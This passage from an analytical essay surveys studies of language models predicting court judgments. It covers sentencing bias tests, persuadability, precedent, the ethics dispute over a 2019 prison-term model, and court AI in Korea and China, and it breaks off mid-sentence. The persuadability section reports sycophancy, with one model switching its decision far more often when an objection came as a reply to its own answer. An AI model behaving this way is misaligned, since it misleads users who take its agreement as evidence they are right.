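All five models are now old. A current language model can write "no crime" without having the phrase on a list, but that does not show it will do so when it should. *The Cases LJP Never Sees* (Lu and colleagues, 2026) looks at an earlier stage of the process, predicting whether prosecutors will bring a case at all. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes its benchmark as covering prosecutors' value-based discretion, which a test built on the four elements alone would miss.

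A model that passed the innocence test could help a prosecutor notice that a file contains nothing about intent. But it could not determine whether the file's contents are true, so it would not protect someone falsely accused in a file that covers all four elements of a crime.

### Changing details that should not matter

A fair model should also ignore facts that have no legal bearing on the case. To test this, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called JudiFair in *LLMs on Trial*. They took 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and wrote versions of each that differed in a single attribute, such as whether the defendant was a man or a woman. The 65 attributes, or "labels", fall into four categories and have 161 possible values in total, which gives 177,100 versions.

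| | Personal characteristics | Other circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| **The crime** | Defendant's sex, ethnicity, education or wealth; victim's age | Date, time and place |
| **The proceedings** | Judge's age; defence lawyer's sex | Level of court; whether the trial was broadcast; how long it took |

The researchers left out cases in which the law makes an attribute relevant. A defendant's occupation, for example, can matter in a bribery trial.

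They measured unfairness in three ways. Inconsistency is the share of judgments in which changing an attribute changes the model's sentence at all. Bias is a change that tends to go in one direction, which they estimated with the equation

ln(sentence in months + 1) = case effect + attribute effect + error

The case effect accounts for everything the versions of one judgment share, so the attribute effect comes only from comparing versions of the same case. Because the equation uses logarithms, an attribute effect of 0.05 means sentences about 5 per cent longer.

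With 96 such comparisons for each model, some will look significant by luck. At a significance threshold of 10 per cent, an unbiased model would produce about ten. Hu and colleagues therefore calculated how likely it was that luck alone would produce at least the number they found, *k*:

P(*k* or more) = Σ C(96, *i*) × 0.1^*i* × 0.9^(96 − *i*), summed from *i* = *k* to 96

The formula treats the comparisons as independent, but they all come from the same 1,100 judgments, so the true probability may be somewhat higher than calculated.

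The third measure, imbalanced inaccuracy, compares how far the model's predictions differ from the courts' actual sentences for each group. Suppose men and women both received 150 months, and a model predicts 100 months for the men and 200 for the women. The model is biased, but its errors are equally large for both groups. If it predicted 150 months for the men and 200 for the women, it would be biased and also less accurate for the women.

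The main analysis covered 15 language models at a temperature of zero, the setting that makes a model's output least random. On average, changing an irrelevant attribute changed the sentence in more than 15 per cent of judgments. Fourteen of the 15 models showed more bias than chance would explain, and 14 showed more imbalanced inaccuracy.

Personal characteristics had a stronger effect than other circumstances. The defendant's wealth produced a significant bias in 10 of 13 models, and the victim's age in only one. The biases mostly ran in the same direction as those earlier research had found in real courts. When the defendant's sex made a difference, women generally received shorter sentences, and when household registration did, rural defendants tended to receive longer ones. But court records cannot explain every bias, because sexual orientation also affected some models' sentences and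 Chinese judgments don't usually mention it.

The level of the court was another frequent source of bias. Higher courts hear more serious cases, so a model may learn to associate them with long sentences and then predict longer ones for an identical crime. In the excavator case, changing only the court could add months to the defendant's predicted sentence.

Hu and colleagues also found that more accurate models tended to be more biased, which makes sense if the real sentences they matched were biased. Models with more random output showed fewer significant biases, probably because noise makes bias harder to detect. An erratic model could therefore pass the bias test without being fairer.

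None of the models was very accurate. Their predicted sentences were off by about 65 months on average, and the average error was 219 per cent of the real sentence. Most of that percentage error must come from predictions that were far too long, because a prediction cannot be too short by more than 100 per cent.

Most of these models were small or medium-sized, and newer ones have replaced them. Within the sample, fairness did not improve with later release or larger size, and a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek did about as badly as the rest. These results give little reason to assume that newer models are free of the problem, though they do not show that newer models still have it.

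The Czech divorce experiment in *Gender Bias in LLMs* shows how much a name can affect a model's answer in a single case. The researchers described the same couple either as Adam and Eve or as Parent1 and Parent2, and gave one parent a serious fault. On average, OpenAI's small model GPT-5 nano proposed that a violent parent have the children 15 per cent of the time if called Parent1 and 2 per cent if called Adam. For a violent Parent2 the average was 5 per cent, and for a violent Eve it was 22 per cent. The answers varied widely over at most 20 runs per version, and the researchers call their evidence preliminary. With most other faults, the names made a smaller difference. For a parent diagnosed with depression, all four averages were between 45 and 49 per cent.

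Language models can also show subtler human biases. People tend to see a victim as more virtuous than someone who behaved the same way but was not harmed, and several models from 2025 showed this tendency even more strongly in short test cases. A prestigious job or employer swayed the models slightly less than it sways people.

A model that passes a fairness test gives the same answer when one of the tested attributes changes, but it might still respond to something correlated with that attribute, such as a village address. A model that gave every defendant ten years in prison would get a perfect score, so passing does not show that the sentences are right.

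Affected people could also use the method themselves. If a court kept the input and the exact version of the model, a defence lawyer could replace "rural" with "urban", run the case several times each way and compare the results. A consistent difference would give the defendant a concrete objection, even if nobody could explain how the model worked.

### How much the advocates matter

Judges should disregard wealth when sentencing, but they should be open to good arguments. If a judge cannot be persuaded, the parties do not get a real hearing, and a judge who always sides with the more skilful advocate is no longer exercising judgment. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) measures where language models fall between these extremes.

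The researchers chose 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which at least one judge had dissented, so that competent lawyers could disagree about the answer. Four language models acted as advocates and wrote short arguments for each side. Another 20 set-ups, some of them the same model with different settings, acted as judges. Each advocate's side was chosen at random. If the quality of the arguments made no difference, each advocate would win half the time, so the researchers measured how far the results departed from one half. If one advocate beats another in 75 cases out of 100, the judge model scores 0.25 for that pair.

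Every judge model favoured some advocates over others. Averaged over all pairings, the stronger advocate won roughly 60 to 70 per cent of the time. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63 and just over 90 per cent of the time, depending on the judge model. The experiment had no human advocates, but the result is worrying for a dismissed worker who writes her own submission against her employer's barrister.

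Some of the advantage came from legal substance. Suttle and Lillis had advocates argue against copies of themselves, with one copy given a summary of the arguments from the real case. That copy won more often in all eight match-ups, usually by a small margin. The judge models also responded to features less related to the merits. Models from the Qwen family tended to favour the side that made more separate points, while Gemini 3 Pro favoured the side that made fewer. A lawyer who knew which model a court used could add or remove points to suit it.

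Two law graduates compared the arguments and, like the judge models, rated GPT-5.1 the best advocate. Neither graduate ranked GPT-4o last, although the judge models did. But the graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs, so human opinion is also an unreliable standard here.

A model can have a low persuadability score and still be easy to sway. GPT-5 nano, at its minimal reasoning setting, had the lowest average score of all the models because it could not tell strong arguments from weak ones. When the researchers reversed the order in which the parties appeared, it changed its decision in 58 per cent of trials, compared with the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin. In another test, the model first decided a case with no arguments and then received only an argument for the side it had rejected. It switched in 82 per cent of trials.

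The large models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI switched in only 7 to 19 per cent of these one-sided trials, which suggests that their decisions depended more on the case itself. But reversing the order of the parties changed 11 to 18 per cent of their decisions. The order of the evidence had a similar effect on an earlier Claude model in the experiment on Chinese civil cases.

How a user presents an objection can matter more than its content. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given only the opposing argument, it switched in 11 per cent of trials. When the same argument came as a reply to the model's own earlier answer, it switched in 55 per cent. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user that comes from training models to be helpful. If a judge tells a chatbot why he disagrees with it, its agreement may therefore be very weak evidence that he is right.

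Suttle and Lillis do not say how persuadable a judge ought to be, and they did not test human judges, who may also favour the better advocate. Newer models have replaced the ones they used, so the exact figures may no longer hold, but the check on order is easy to repeat. A court could run every case twice, swapping the order of the parties, and discard the output whenever the winner changed. The remaining outputs would not depend on which party came first, but they could still be wrong or reflect the difference in skill between the lawyers.

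### Precedent as the standard

Hard cases have no agreed correct answer, so some researchers compare models with judges. Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o a war-crimes appeal that judges and law students had decided in an earlier experiment. GPT-4o differed most from the judges when the defendant was sympathetic and the precedent supported his conviction. It upheld the conviction in all 25 runs of that version, compared with about 40 per cent of the judges and about 91 per cent of the students.

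GPT-4o followed the law and ignored an irrelevant fact, but Posner and Saran do not think this made it the better judge. They point out that the students decided in much the same way, and that few people would rather have students than experienced judges on the bench. They add that judges can depart from a rule to prevent results that are unjust or that the public would not accept. But the comparison with students assumes that experience improves this kind of decision. If sympathy was irrelevant, the students may have done better on this point, even if they would make worse judges overall.

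The law does not settle the matter either. The defendant had supplied an army that committed war crimes, and the legal question was whether his help had to be "specifically directed" at those crimes. In 2013, the appeals chamber of the real tribunal held that it did and overturned the conviction on which the experiment was based. In 2014, the same chamber held in another case that specific direction was unnecessary. Each participant in the experiment received a non-binding precedent supporting one of the two positions. GPT-4o followed the precedent it was given, which showed that it could apply a ruling but not that the ruling was right.

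The judges' results also call for caution, because only 31 judges took part, they had an hour, and three gave reasons that contradicted their own decisions. The variation between the 100 runs of GPT-4o comes from randomness within one model, so the runs are not equivalent to 100 judges with different lives and opinions.

The judges never mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, so anyone who read them, including a defendant preparing an appeal, would have found only ordinary legal arguments. A language model trained on such texts learns the official account of how judges decide, and Posner and Saran suggest this is why GPT-4o kept to the rules so closely. The model still upheld the conviction when they told it to decide as a legal realist, someone who thinks judges do and should look beyond the rules.

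Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o to predict how many of 25 federal judges would uphold a conviction in each of four versions of a case. It predicted 18 for three versions and 17 for the fourth. The real judges had upheld the conviction about 40 per cent of the time in one version and every time in another. This is a serious weakness in a forecasting tool, because a defendant deciding whether to appeal would have received almost the same forecast in every version.

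Posner and Saran reran the main experiment 14 times, mostly on newer models, and 12 of the reruns gave results closer to the students' than to the judges'. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the newest models, was far from both groups. The two exceptions came from GPT-4.1, which followed precedent and also responded to sympathy at a temperature of 1.0, but tended to go against precedent at 0.7.

A test result therefore applies only to the model and settings that were tested. A court that buys a system should repeat the tests on the version it will use, and again after every update. Otherwise the vendor can truthfully advertise a passing result that came from a different system.

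A model that reliably follows precedent would be qualified to warn a judge that a draft ruling departs from earlier ones. Posner and Saran can also imagine AI deciding minor disputes in which the rules apply mechanically, with human judges reviewing the results. Neither use would let the model decide when a precedent should not be followed.

### The judges' average as the standard

Sentencing allows a different test, which compares a model's sentences with the average of those that many judges would impose. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) did this by giving 123 retired judges and versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude the same two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' did, and all three models were closer to the judges' average than the judges typically were.

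The study acknowledges that nobody knows the correct sentence. It argues that the average of the judges' sentences is a minimal standard, and that a model which comes closer to it than the judges do is also closer to any plausible correct answer. Suppose five judges give sentences of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 years. The average is 6 years, and the judges' sentences differ from it by an average of 2.4 years. A model that gives 7 years differs from it by only one year.

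- If the correct sentence is 9 years, the model is off by 2 years and the judges by 3.4 on average.
- If the correct sentence is 3 years, the model is off by 4 years and the judges again by 3.4.

A sentence closer to the judges' average is not necessarily closer to the correct one. A model that matched the average exactly could never do worse than the judges typically do, and one that came very close would rarely do worse. This would benefit defendants because their sentences would depend less on which judge hears the case, but it would not correct mistakes that the judges share.

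Consistency is also easier to achieve with two cases than with thousands. In JudiFair, the models' predictions differed from the real sentences by more than five years on average, although these were different models tested on different cases under Chinese law. A model may predict the usual sentence for a typical rape and still fail to account for what makes the next case unusual.

If the result held for many kinds of crime, a court could reasonably treat the model's number as a rough guide to what other judges would do. How the number was labelled would matter, because a judge who believed it was the correct sentence might move their own sentence further towards it.

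### Remembered rulings

The newest models usually agree with courts. Zheng and colleagues gave ten models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, the facts and the main legal question from 110 US Supreme Court cases. On average, the models' answers matched the majority's in 91 per cent of cases. Always giving the more common answer would have matched the majority's in 57 per cent.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models were mostly recalling the rulings, which dated from 2005 to 2025. The result would be extraordinary if the models had forecast them. Every case also had a dissent, so even a model that reasoned its way to the majority's answer would have been siding with one group of expert judges against another.

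The researchers then tried to predict individual judges' answers. They gave each model a profile of a judge's legal philosophy, such as whether the judge puts the text of a law above its purpose. The profile was drawn from earlier opinions, and the judge's name was withheld. Half of the answers to predict came from majority opinions and half from dissents, so a model that ignored the profile would be right 50 per cent of the time. With the profile, the models averaged 62 per cent, and the best, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 71 per cent.

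Profiles therefore carry some information about how a judge will decide, which GPT-4o had failed to supply when Posner and Saran asked it to predict the decisions of a group of judges. But the models' average accuracy combines 83 per cent on majority opinions with only 41 per cent on dissents. A lawyer who relied on such a forecast would be misled most often about judges who were going to dissent.

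## The dispute over a paper that predicted prison terms

Tests like these show how a model fails, but they don't settle whether anyone should build it. Researchers in legal AI argued over that after *Charge-Based Prison Term Prediction with Deep Gating Network* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2019) described a model that predicts a separate prison term for each crime in a Chinese case. The paper was presented at EMNLP, a leading conference on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. Four of its five authors worked for Gridsum, a company in Beijing.

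### How the model worked

Earlier systems predicted one total prison term, although courts often convict a defendant of several crimes at once. In the paper's example, a man called Cui got into a conflict in a bar and later bit a police officer's arm at the station. The court gave him 12 months for creating disturbances and another 12 for obstructing public affairs, and only some of the facts are relevant to each charge.

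The model processes the prosecutors' accusation once for each charge. It represents every word as a list of numbers and multiplies them by "gates", which are values between 0 and 1 that depend on the charge. If training works as intended, when the charge is obstructing public affairs, the numbers for the words describing the bite stay almost unchanged, while those for the argument in the bar shrink towards zero. After several rounds of this, a final network converts the remaining numbers into a number of months.

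The researchers combined the separate terms with a simple formula:

total = (longest single term + sum of all terms) / 2, up to a maximum of 240 months

Chinese law generally lets the court choose a total between the longest term and the sum of the terms. The researchers used the midpoint for simplicity, so their formula sets a total that the law leaves to a judge. If the model predicted both of Cui's terms correctly, the longest would be 12 months and the sum 24, and the formula would give a total of (12 + 24) / 2 = 18 months.

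The dataset held 238,749 cases and 157 kinds of charge, and every case ended in a prison term of between 1 and 240 months. In 40 per cent of test cases, the model's predicted total term was within 20 per cent of the real one, compared with 36 per cent for the best older method. For a five-year sentence, that range runs from four to six years. The model predicted the term to the exact month in about 9 per cent of cases.

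Training also penalised relative rather than absolute errors, so a one-year error (predicting 24 months instead of 12) counted about as much as a five-year error (predicting 120 months instead of 60).

Chen, Cai and colleagues warned that the model might learn past discrimination, and that mistakes could mean "people losing years of their lives in prison" or dangerous criminals going free. They recommended using the system only when other judges review a presiding judge's ruling, where it could serve as "one anonymous checker".

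The model suits review after the verdict in one respect, because it needs the charges as input and the researchers took them from the verdicts. Anyone using it before the verdict would have to guess the charges. But if the checker flagged every case in which its predicted total term differed from the judge's by more than 20 per cent, it would flag about six in ten ordinary sentences, based on the test results. Reviewing judges would either learn to ignore the flags or start writing explanations for normal sentences. A defendant could hardly question a checker whose part in the review was anonymous.

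### The objection from Melbourne

Leins, Lau and Baldwin (2020), in *Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death*, asked whether the conference should have accepted the paper, who should have made that decision, and on what basis. They said they did not want to shame its authors and credited them with raising concerns about how courts might use the model, but thought the authors had overlooked the ethics of the data.

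They examined the data using questions from two published checklists for documenting datasets. The paper mentioned no contact with the defendants and no ethical review. The published records omitted first names but kept surnames and places, so a reader might recognise a defendant from an ethnic minority in a thinly populated area. If a court later cleared someone, the dataset could still present that person as guilty, which would harm their reputation even if nobody ever ran the model.

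Leins and colleagues also discussed "dual use", which means using something built for one purpose for another, possibly harmful one. They compared the paper with research by Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist who found a way to make bird flu spread between ferrets. The Dutch government made him apply for an export licence before publishing, and later granted it. Leins and colleagues also compared the paper with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages over nine months in 2019 while looking for signs of misuse.

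For the prison-term model, though, they were more concerned about its primary use. They asked how much weight judges should give the model when using it as planned, and what biases it had learned. They suggested that courts should perhaps not use algorithms at all for decisions about freedom and, in some cases, life and death.

They drew on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who in 1996 gave four reasons why computers make it hard to hold anyone responsible. Many people build each system, errors are inevitable, users blame the computer, and developers don't want to be held responsible for what they made. All four reasons apply when a court buys a prediction tool.

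Leins and colleagues were more tentative about who should decide. EMNLP's rules in 2019 gave reviewers no basis for rejecting a paper on ethical grounds. The 2020 conference asked authors to discuss ethical issues and reserved the right to reject papers that breached the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body. Leins and colleagues doubted that the separate association that runs such conferences should act as an ethical gatekeeper, or had the means to. They suggested that authors could document every new dataset, and could release code and models with a risk assessment and a plan for managing any risks.

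### The reply: academic freedom and different norms

In *On the Ethical Limits of Natural Language Processing on Legal Text*, Tsarapatsanis and Aletras (2021) defended publication. Both had worked on the 2016 Strasbourg study, which also used public judgments containing private information, so the privacy objection applied to their own research too.

Tsarapatsanis and Aletras argued mainly from academic freedom, the freedom of scholars to choose their topics and standards without undue pressure. Some people value it for the discoveries it produces, and others because interfering with honest inquiry wrongs the researcher. Tsarapatsanis and Aletras argued that, on either view, a merely possible harm is not enough to block a paper. They proposed a presumption in favour of research, with the burden on critics to show that serious harm was at least significantly probable.

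They applied this to the prison-term paper and judged the chance of unacceptable use in Chinese courts to be small, even "almost completely theoretical". They admitted that they were not experts on Chinese law or politics and might be wrong.

They also argued that legal and ethical norms differ between countries. The European Union and Australia protect personal data strictly, while other places are more permissive. Open trials and published judgments have long served as a protection against secret punishment. They asked why a researcher in Singapore or the United States should have to follow a European idea of privacy. They warned against "moralism", meaning judging research by moral demands beyond the law and minimal duties such as not harming others.

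### How well the two arguments hold up

Both sides mistook the cases for decisions of China's Supreme People's Court. Leins and colleagues therefore wrote that no appeal was possible. Tsarapatsanis and Aletras found the same idea reassuring, reasoning that the cases were very unlikely to reopen because supreme courts have the final say. But the records came from a website that the Supreme People's Court runs for courts at every level, and a bar fight punished with a year in prison is an ordinary case for a local court. Higher courts can overturn such judgments, so the concern about people who are later cleared is stronger than either side realised.

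Much of the reply also dealt with dual use, which Leins and colleagues had said was not the main problem. Chen, Cai and colleagues had themselves recommended a role for the model in court, so nobody needed to divert it to a new purpose. Later evidence also counts against the "theoretical" estimate. Liao, Qin and colleagues (2026) write in *VERDICT* that judgment prediction increasingly supports busy courts and public legal services, citing among other sources a 2024 work report by the Supreme People's Court. This shows that the general concern was realistic, although it doesn't show that any court used the 2019 model.

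The weakest part of the reply is that it puts the burden of proof on critics. A critic in Melbourne cannot inspect a Beijing company's contracts or ask its customers what they plan to do. If critics can overcome the presumption only with evidence they have no access to, it will nearly always stand. It would be fairer to ask authors to say who paid for the work and who is likely to use it, and then let critics argue about the consequences.

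The argument that norms differ is more convincing for privacy than for punishment. Reasonable people disagree about whether a published judgment should remain easy to search. But Tsarapatsanis and Aletras accept a duty not to harm others, and a man who serves six months too long because of a faulty prediction is harmed by both Chinese and European standards.

Still, the case for publishing the paper is strong, for a reason neither side develops. Outsiders know that the model's predictions were off by more than 20 per cent in six cases out of ten because the paper reported it. If the conference had rejected the paper, Gridsum could have gone on developing the system, and a defence lawyer who encountered it in court would have had nothing to cite. The debate treated publishing the model and using it in court as one decision. Different people should make these decisions on different evidence,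 so a conference can reasonably publish a model that no court should use.

### Why a judge is harder to automate than a lawyer

Leins and colleagues gave little argument for keeping algorithms out of sentencing altogether. Valvoda, Thompson and colleagues make a fuller case in *The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors* (2024), writing mainly about common law countries such as England and the United States, where one court's ruling can bind later courts. They do not oppose legal AI in general, and say that refusing to use it could be a moral failure, like withholding a new medical treatment.

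Valvoda and colleagues see three technical obstacles to automating a judge. The first is finding the facts. In the invented excavator case, the man's guilt depends on whether he honestly believed the machine was his, and a judge may have to decide that by watching him answer questions. They doubt that software can decide this from text alone. They borrow a thought experiment in which an octopus taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns to predict the messages, but never understands them because it has never been on land.

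A judge in a common law country also has to develop the law. A model bases its predictions on old judgments, but courts sometimes have to reinterpret a precedent because society has changed. Finally, judges must give reasons that the public can understand and dispute, which Valvoda and colleagues say current models cannot do.

Some of this is out of date, because language models now write fluent reasons and many can process images and sound. Fluency doesn't remove the last obstacle, though. In the freedom-of-expression study, GPT-5.4's legal analysis was rated better, but its predictions were no better. A video of a witness also doesn't reveal whether the witness is lying. Valvoda and colleagues, who concede that this is hard for human judges too, expect technical progress to ease all three problems. Paar (2026), a legal scholar at the University of Graz, disagrees, arguing that human and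 machine intelligence differ in kind and that AI is structurally incompatible with judicial decision-making.

Suppose the technology did become as good as a human judge. Valvoda and colleagues think three ethical risks would remain.

One risk is centralised power. England has 3,174 judicial posts spread across the country, and the judges who hold them can check one another. A judge who habitually adds six months too many harms only the defendants in that judge's court, but if every court relies on a model with the same fault, all defendants are harmed and there is no different court to compare with.

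A second risk is that the system becomes brittle. A power cut or cyberattack could stop many courts at once. A bad rule could also spread faster than anyone could review it, which would be especially damaging in areas such as land and contract law, where people base their plans on past rulings.

The third is a lack of accountability. Valvoda and colleagues compare legal software with self-driving cars. Manufacturers usually deny responsibility for a crash when the car only helps with steering or braking. They accept it when the car can drive itself fully in some conditions. Responsibility is uncertain in between, when the car drives but a human must be ready to take over. A prediction shown to a judge resembles steering or braking assistance. US courts have reasoned similarly about risk scores, as in *State v. Loomis*, where the judge remained responsible for the sentence.

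Valvoda and colleagues say that responsibility for an error could fall on the researchers who designed the system, the engineers who implemented it, or the provider that offers the service. They call the choice political and recommend that somebody make it, but they don't say which party it should be.

Cui's case suggests that who is responsible depends on the error. If he received 18 months because reviewing judges trusted the midpoint formula, the researchers should explain why they chose it. If an engineer's code matched the bite to the wrong charge, the engineer's employer should answer for the faulty product. If a provider encouraged courts to use the system before the verdict, against the researchers' advice, the provider should answer for that. The list leaves out the court that bought the system and the judges who relied on it. Cui would have to go to the court or the judges first,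 because he has no dealings with the researchers, the engineer's employer or the provider.

Valvoda and colleagues conclude that tools for lawyers raise fewer problems than tools for judges. A lawyer's job is to persuade a judge, and success at that is easier to measure than justice. Lawyers do not make binding law, and competing firms will probably choose different tools, so one fault is less likely to affect everybody. If a tool fails, the client can hold the firm liable for malpractice. Valvoda and colleagues therefore want researchers to collect more of the text that lawyers write, especially briefs that set out each side's evidence and arguments.

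This argument is persuasive for the lawyer's own client, who can at least complain to someone with a duty to listen. It is less persuasive for the person on the other side, such as the injured cyclist, who has no contract with the insurer's lawyers and may never learn that they used a forecast. Valvoda and colleagues note that most disputes settle before trial, so a tool for lawyers may affect more people's money than one for judges.

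Their argument also needs some adjustment for China, where precedent does not bind courts in the same way, so a local judge sentencing Cui is hardly making new law. Centralisation matters more there because a national court system can introduce the same software everywhere.

### A popular task with few obvious users

Even if lawyers are the safer customers, they may not want predictions. In *The Law and NLP*, Mahari, Stammbach and colleagues (2023) think that the field has paid too little attention to what lawyers need. They reviewed 171 papers that cited a well-known overview of legal NLP, a different selection from the 171 in the review of court-prediction studies. Judgment prediction was the most common goal, at 20 per cent of the papers. Only 10 per cent were mainly interdisciplinary, and just one law review article cited the overview.

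Mahari and colleagues argue that judgment prediction has little practical use because judges write up the facts with the outcome in mind, as in the Strasbourg studies, and because an automated judgment could harm litigants and weaken trust in the courts. They also draw on a survey of more than 50 senior lawyers from 17 countries, in which document drafting and review, legal research and case analysis stood out as useful applications.

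They would rather see researchers work on access to justice. Low-income people in the United States get inadequate help or none with about 92 per cent of their civil legal problems. A tool that explains an eviction notice in plain language might help a tenant more than one that predicts the chance of winning.

The lawyers surveyed were attending a Harvard programme for law firm leaders and do not represent the profession, let alone the tenants who cannot afford a lawyer. Mahari and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also concede that prediction might help with small disputes that would otherwise never reach court, reveal bias in past decisions, or show a litigant how a particular judge tends to rule.

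Lack of demand from lawyers is also only partly reassuring. A court administration with a backlog may want predictions even if no law firm does, and it can show them to judges without asking the parties.

### What ethics statements promise

Conferences now routinely ask for the kind of discussion that EMNLP began to require in 2020, and authors usually respond with a paragraph or two near the end of the paper. These statements are often the only place where the people who build a system write about the people it might affect. Three examples, one written before the requirement, mention different harms.

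| Statement | What it recommends | Harms it mentions | Who answers for an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2019 | Use the system only to check a ruling that a judge has already made | Years lost in prison, release of dangerous criminals, discrimination | No one |
| Mahari and colleagues, 2023 | More collaboration between lawyers and NLP researchers | Bias, loss of human oversight, loss of trust in the legal system | No one |
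| Liao and colleagues, 2026 | Judges review every result as the "final safeguard" | Exposure of personal information, bias, threats to judicial fairness | No one explicitly, though judges must do the checking |

Only the 2019 statement mentions prison, and it is the one written before the conference asked for such statements. None mentions losing money or property. Liao and colleagues touch on reputation only indirectly, when they explain that they removed personal information from their data. Three statements are too few to show a trend. Pu and colleagues came closer to naming a concrete financial harm by ruling out "settlement anchoring", but that does not stop an insurer from trying it.

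The promise that a judge will be the final safeguard needs scrutiny because it seems the closest to an answer on accountability. Liao and colleagues built a system in which several language models act as a court clerk, a judicial assistant, a judge who drafts the ruling, a supervisor who passes or rejects the draft, and a presiding judge. They tested it on judgments from 2025, which postdate the models' training data. It predicted the right charge in 86 per cent of cases and the right band of prison terms in 46 per cent.

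A human judge reviewing the system's results would therefore need to catch a wrong charge in about one case in seven and a wrong range of prison terms in more than half. The statement includes no method for catching these errors. Judges would gain little from the system if they had to work out the right sentence independently, and starting from its answer could bias them towards it (anchoring).

In an example from the paper, a man named Zhang, drinking at a barbecue stall, hit a stranger with a beer bottle because the stranger had looked at him. The drafting model proposed intentional injury. The supervising model rejected the draft because the attack was in public and had no personal motive, and the final result was "picking quarrels and provoking trouble". That label was correct, but the offence normally carries up to five years in prison, while intentional injury carries at most three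 if the injury is minor. If the supervising model had been wrong, its written explanation would have helped a defence lawyer challenge the result, but only if the court disclosed it. Liao and colleagues promise reviewable reasoning, but their ethics statement gives Zhang no right to see it.

"Charge-Based Prison Term Prediction with Deep Gating Network" could have included a short statement that was more useful than a general warning about misuse. It could have said that the model's total is off by more than 20 per cent in most cases, that Gridsum will investigate reported errors, and that no court should use the model without giving the defendant a copy of the output. Researchers cannot force a court to follow such conditions, but a defendant could point to them if the court ignored them.

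### Engineers and jurists in South Korea

These arguments can be tested in practice in South Korea, where courts are planning AI for sentencing and can still choose the conditions. *Governing adjudication with AI* (Choi and Oh, 2026) reviewed Korean research on judgment prediction and found little overlap between engineers' work building and testing models and legal scholars' work on what the law should allow. No study in either group was coauthored by an engineer and a jurist, and none of the legal studies evaluated a Korean model.

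That separation affects the people courts sentence. An engineer may choose a convenient prediction target, such as the total number of months in prison, without noticing the legal decisions it leaves out, and a jurist may demand fairness or transparency in terms that nobody can test.

According to Choi and Oh, the Supreme Court of Korea adopted a staged Judicial AI Roadmap in December 2025, whose tasks include improvements to the sentencing system and the assessment of reoffending. The sentencing part follows advice from the judiciary's AI committee. In August 2025, MLex's *AI may be used to support trial sentencing, South Korea panel advises* (2025) reported, citing an official statement, that the committee backed a gradual introduction of AI in criminal trials and sentencing, provided that someone verifies the technology is fair and reliable and that judges make the final review.

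The committee may do some of that verification. The Asia Business Daily reported when the committee launched that it would set the direction for AI in the courts, review development projects and the roadmap, and serve as a verification body. Its members include judges with technical knowledge, which should help. But because the committee also sets the direction for these projects, it is not well placed to tell the public if one fails.

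Choi and Oh want engineers and jurists to build three constitutional values into the design instead of adding safeguards later. These are judicial independence, the duty to give reasons, and the culpability principle, which holds that punishment must not exceed the offender's blame for the crime. The culpability principle is in tension with the assessment of reoffending, because a risk score estimates what a defendant might do, not his blame for what he did. A court that lengthened a sentence because of a high score would have to explain how the extra months reflected his guilt.

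They also propose predicting in three stages that follow Korean criminal procedure: whether the defendant is guilty, which provision applies, and what the sentence should be. The 2019 Chinese model predicted only the sentence and could not return an acquittal. With separate stages, "not guilty" becomes a possible output, and a defendant who disputes a prediction can say which stage went wrong. Developers would still need enough acquittals to train the first stage, which was a serious difficulty with Chinese data.

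Choi and Oh want controlled access to court data and simple models that people can interpret before any court uses a system. They suggest two common techniques for showing what influenced a prediction. SHAP estimates how much each feature of a case raised or lowered the result. LIME makes many small changes to the input and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions. Either might show, for example, that an earlier conviction added four months to the predicted term and repayment removed three. A lawyer could object if a village address had added two. Neither technique would show that four months was the right amount for the conviction, so a judge would still have to give legal reasons for it.

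The courts have money for this work but have been slow to spend it. *법원 AI 예산 108억원 편성하고도 집행 0원* (iNews24, October 2026) reported figures that Kim Dong-ah, a member of parliament, had obtained from the courts. The 2026 budget included 6.6 billion won for sentencing support and 4.2 billion for trial support, and by September the courts had spent none of either amount. They had not yet chosen a contractor for the sentencing project. The trial-support project was further along, with a four-year contract worth 14.5 billion won, and in the first half of the year the courts spent money left over from 2025 on it.

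Trial support involves preparing about 7.2 million court records for AI to search and learn from, including the complaints and briefs that parties file. Valvoda and colleagues wanted researchers to use such filings because they come from lawyers and predate the judgment. Using the records also raises again the questions that Leins and colleagues asked about the Chinese data. According to Kim's office, the court administration did not carry out a separate privacy assessment, on the grounds that a 2022 assessment of its electronic litigation system had found no problems. Kim's office argued that the courts' own rules require a new assessment when a system changes.

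The project may also directly affect people's money. Park's *Summary of Case Issues... Court Develops 'Trial Support AI'* reports that the planned system will analyse similar cases in mediation and present the sums that courts awarded. A dismissed worker who gets such a figure from the court may well assume that the claim is worth that much and settle for it. The three stages that Choi and Oh propose would not help the worker, because they cover criminal cases. The worker would need to know which earlier cases produced the figure, and whom to ask if those were the wrong cases to use.

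## Chinese courts and prosecutors: Shanghai and Shenzhen

Prosecutors and judges in Shanghai have had software for criminal cases, which officials call the "206" system, since July 2017. Xinhua's *Shanghai improves legal practice with intelligent system* (2019) reported that it had helped with more than 31,000 cases in under two years. In *When Algorithms Meet Justice*, the legal scholars Wu and Lin describe how officials use it, drawing on fieldwork and data from the city's prosecution service.

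### From a case file to a plea offer

The Shanghai High People's Court built the 206 software with iFlyTek, a Chinese AI company. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *China* (2025), more than 400 officials from the courts, the prosecution service and the police advised about 300 iFlyTek employees on the legal standards the software should apply. The project first aimed to make criminal case outcomes more uniform, partly by automatically checking that each file contained the required evidence. The software can find a witness statement in the file but cannot tell whether the witness lied, so a Shanghai police officer went too far in 2019 in saying that it made fabricating or omitting evidence impossible.

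The system also predicts sentences. It learns from past criminal cases, using the punishment the law allows, the starting point for the offence, the sentence the court gave and the circumstances that affected it. In a theft case, it works roughly as follows:

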